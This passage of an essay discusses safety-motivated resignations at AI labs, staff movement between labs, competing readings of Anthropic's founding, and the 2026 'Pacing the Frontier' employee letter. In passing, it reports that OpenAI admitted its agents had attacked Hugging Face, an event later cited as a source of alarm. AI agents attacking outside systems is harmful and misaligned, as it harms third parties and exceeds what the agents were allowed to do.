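The dispute over military use shows how much it matters who makes the decision. Google did not change its contract despite more than 250 signatures from objectors, while at Anthropic, Dario Amodei shared the objectors' view and refused the Pentagon's terms himself.

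### The resignations from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's account of his Wall Street Journal interview, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

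In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports the researcher's view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Two of his former colleagues supported part of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

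Schneider's theory would predict this for a lab whose founders talked about danger from the start. But if Coxon is right, a workforce can be unusually worried and still race. Competition then limits the effect of its shared beliefs, even when senior managers hold them too.

Coxon was mostly making a prediction about Anthropic. He says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a lab under pressure to race eventually has "to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pressing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may not have seen how it handled a difficult launch. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

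Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said sets out when to slow development, but by then the policy no longer contained a general promise to pause.

Mrinank Sharma's earlier resignation from Anthropic is harder to interpret. Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* quotes him as saying that people in the organisation "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". CNN notes that he referred to Anthropic only vaguely and did not say why he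 was leaving. He also said he had achieved what he wanted there. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. His letter is better evidence of his state of mind than of Anthropic's conduct, because it gives no example of a decision that went wrong.

The attention these people received had little to do with how much they knew. Sharma's letter drew about 1 million views in its first 48 hours, while Coxon, who was more junior, passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, as the public had turned against data centres in between. He adds that people may come to believe a claim simply because they keep seeing it. Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce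 a bill to pause AI development.

Amodei published his proposal to slow the industry down in the same week. Nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation prompted it, but a resignation can evidently start a public argument that an internal complaint would not. A resignation is not evidence of which company is the most careless, because a lab that hires many worried people will probably have more worried people leave. Before Coxon, most of the public criticism had concerned OpenAI.

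### Knowledge that moves with people

Researchers who change jobs also take with them what they know about building models. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, a 2006 paper by the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer, found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computing centres outside California. Rates in other Californian computing centres were similar to Silicon Valley's, so the state's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because people in California's other industries did not change employers more often than people elsewhere.

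The study's explanation depends on how computer firms innovate. Several firms try different designs for the same component, and nobody knows in advance which will work. When staff can move quickly to the firm with the best design, the whole industry improves faster. But each firm then has less reason to invest in knowledge that may soon belong to a competitor. The study counted job changes and did not measure what people took with them, so it supports the argument about knowledge only indirectly.

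In AI, knowing which methods failed may be as valuable as having a finished design. Suppose the leading lab is 26 weeks ahead of its rival. It tried ten ways of training a model, each taking two weeks, and only the last one worked. If the rival hires a researcher who remembers the nine failures, it can skip 18 weeks of experiments and cut the lead to eight weeks, without the researcher copying any files. The real saving would probably be smaller, since labs run experiments in parallel and a method that fails at one lab may work at another.

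In the race model, a narrower lead leaves the leader less room for precautions. If a researcher's move to a rival narrows the lead, the leader can therefore become less careful, even if nobody there has changed their mind about safety and the researcher left out of concern for it.

Recruits also bring knowledge about safety, such as how a former employer tests for dangerous capabilities or which warning signs it missed. This could help a lab that is behind on safety more than one that is ahead. But labs already publish many of their safety methods, which they have less reason to keep secret than commercial ones, so job changes probably do more to spread commercial secrets than safety techniques.

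People who change labs can take their technical knowledge with them more easily than their authority. Someone who could delay a launch at one lab has to earn that power again at the next, or negotiate for it before joining. Leike took his experience of running a large alignment team to Anthropic, but the team stayed at OpenAI, which disbanded it.

One person's expertise can quickly reach several competing labs. Three were able to draw on John Schulman's in less than two years. Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) reports that Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment and had left by February 2025. By July 2026 he was chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

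### Two readings of Anthropic's founding

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has presented itself ever since as the more responsible lab. One founder, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and had helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that preceded ChatGPT. He and his colleagues therefore brought to Anthropic both a concern about safety and some of the best knowledge anywhere of how to build large models.

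On the favourable reading, the staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic took careful habits to a company where those habits would have more influence. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic began to offer Claude in 2023. Anthropic also published the first scaling policy. OpenAI safety researchers who became unhappy could move to Anthropic and continue the same work at the frontier. Without Anthropic, some might have left AI development altogether, and OpenAI might have taken the others' threats to leave less seriously.

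Critics argue that the founders added another very capable competitor to the race. In the race model, adding teams usually increases the danger. Anthropic may even have sped up its rivals while it was still holding back its own model. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Critics also blame the founders for their earlier work on GPT-3, which showed other companies how much they could gain by building larger models.

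Staff at any lab could come to believe that their own employer should be the first to build very powerful AI, as Coxon says Anthropic's staff do. Kokotajlo told Goldman that this was to be expected, because each company's incentives push its staff to believe that its victory would be good for humanity. Anthropic's staff could still be right, but their belief is little evidence that they are.

Both readings depend on what would have happened if the founders had stayed. They might have slowed OpenAI down, and Hirschman's account suggests that the company lost some of its most effective internal critics when they left. But Sutskever and Leike stayed and ran a team with a public mandate, and both had resigned by mid-2024, so a few more allies might not have been enough. Competition from Google might also have kept OpenAI from moving slowly for long, since Google had invented the transformer and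 could afford to train models of the same size.

The favourable reading is convincing about written policies, because other labs published theirs soon after Anthropic did. It is less convincing about restraint, because several labs, including Anthropic, later weakened their promises and cited competitors as a reason. The critical reading has become stronger as Anthropic has grown from a small research company that sold nothing in 2021 to the commercial leader by September 2026. Its rivals were then hurrying partly to keep up with a lab that some of their former colleagues had founded for the sake of safety.

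### A letter from rival employees

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

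A copy of the signatory list of *Pacing the Frontier* from the day of publication has 1,134 entries:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Leike, Schulman, Hubinger and Coxon also signed, so Coxon had tried a collective appeal six weeks before he resigned. Concern about the pace of development exists at several companies, including large technology firms as well as stand-alone labs.

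It may not be equally common everywhere. Anthropic supplied almost half of the signatures, although Google employs far more people. People who share the signatories' views may be more likely to join Anthropic, but its staff could also have felt safe signing because their chief executive had signed. Amazon and Microsoft contributed hardly anyone, and it is unclear from the list whether their staff disagreed, were afraid or never heard about it in time. About a quarter of all signatories remained anonymous, a smaller share than in 2024, when six of the 13 people behind *A Right to Warn* withheld their names, according to The Hill. The earlier letter was riskier to sign because it criticised the companies directly.

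The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* agreed on less than a reader might assume from their number, as The Decoder also points out. In the comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the race had to slow down for humanity to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. The signatories agreed that the industry should prepare the means to slow down, and many thought no company could do it alone.

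Staff movement may have contributed to this shared belief, because people who have worked at two or three labs know and trust colleagues at each. The belief could also come from the training and conferences that people in a small field share, or from the alarm that followed the attack on Hugging Face. The letter isn't enough evidence to tell these causes apart.

The employee letter's clearest effect was to make private worries public. Schulman wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. An employee who wants to slow down may keep quiet if she thinks that staff at rival labs want to press ahead. Once she and more than a thousand others have signed the same letter, she knows that many of them don't want to press ahead, and they know the same about her. OpenAI supported the idea as a company. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter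 Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes its statement that the world might one day need to pace AI development. A week after the letter, US congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorsed it in *STATEMENT* and called for mandatory rules.

The letter probably made Amodei's September proposal easier to put forward, since he and senior people at rival companies had already signed a text on the same subject. There is less reason to think it caused that summer's pauses, since Anthropic had already stopped its cybersecurity tests and OpenAI gave other reasons for its August pause. Sam Altman also began talking about pacing after the attack, which he said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

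Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed another letter that year, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged both companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Staff at the rival firms agreed on what their employers should refuse, but neither company was willing to lose a contract, and both made deals with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract protected the limits that Anthropic had insisted on, but Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in it.
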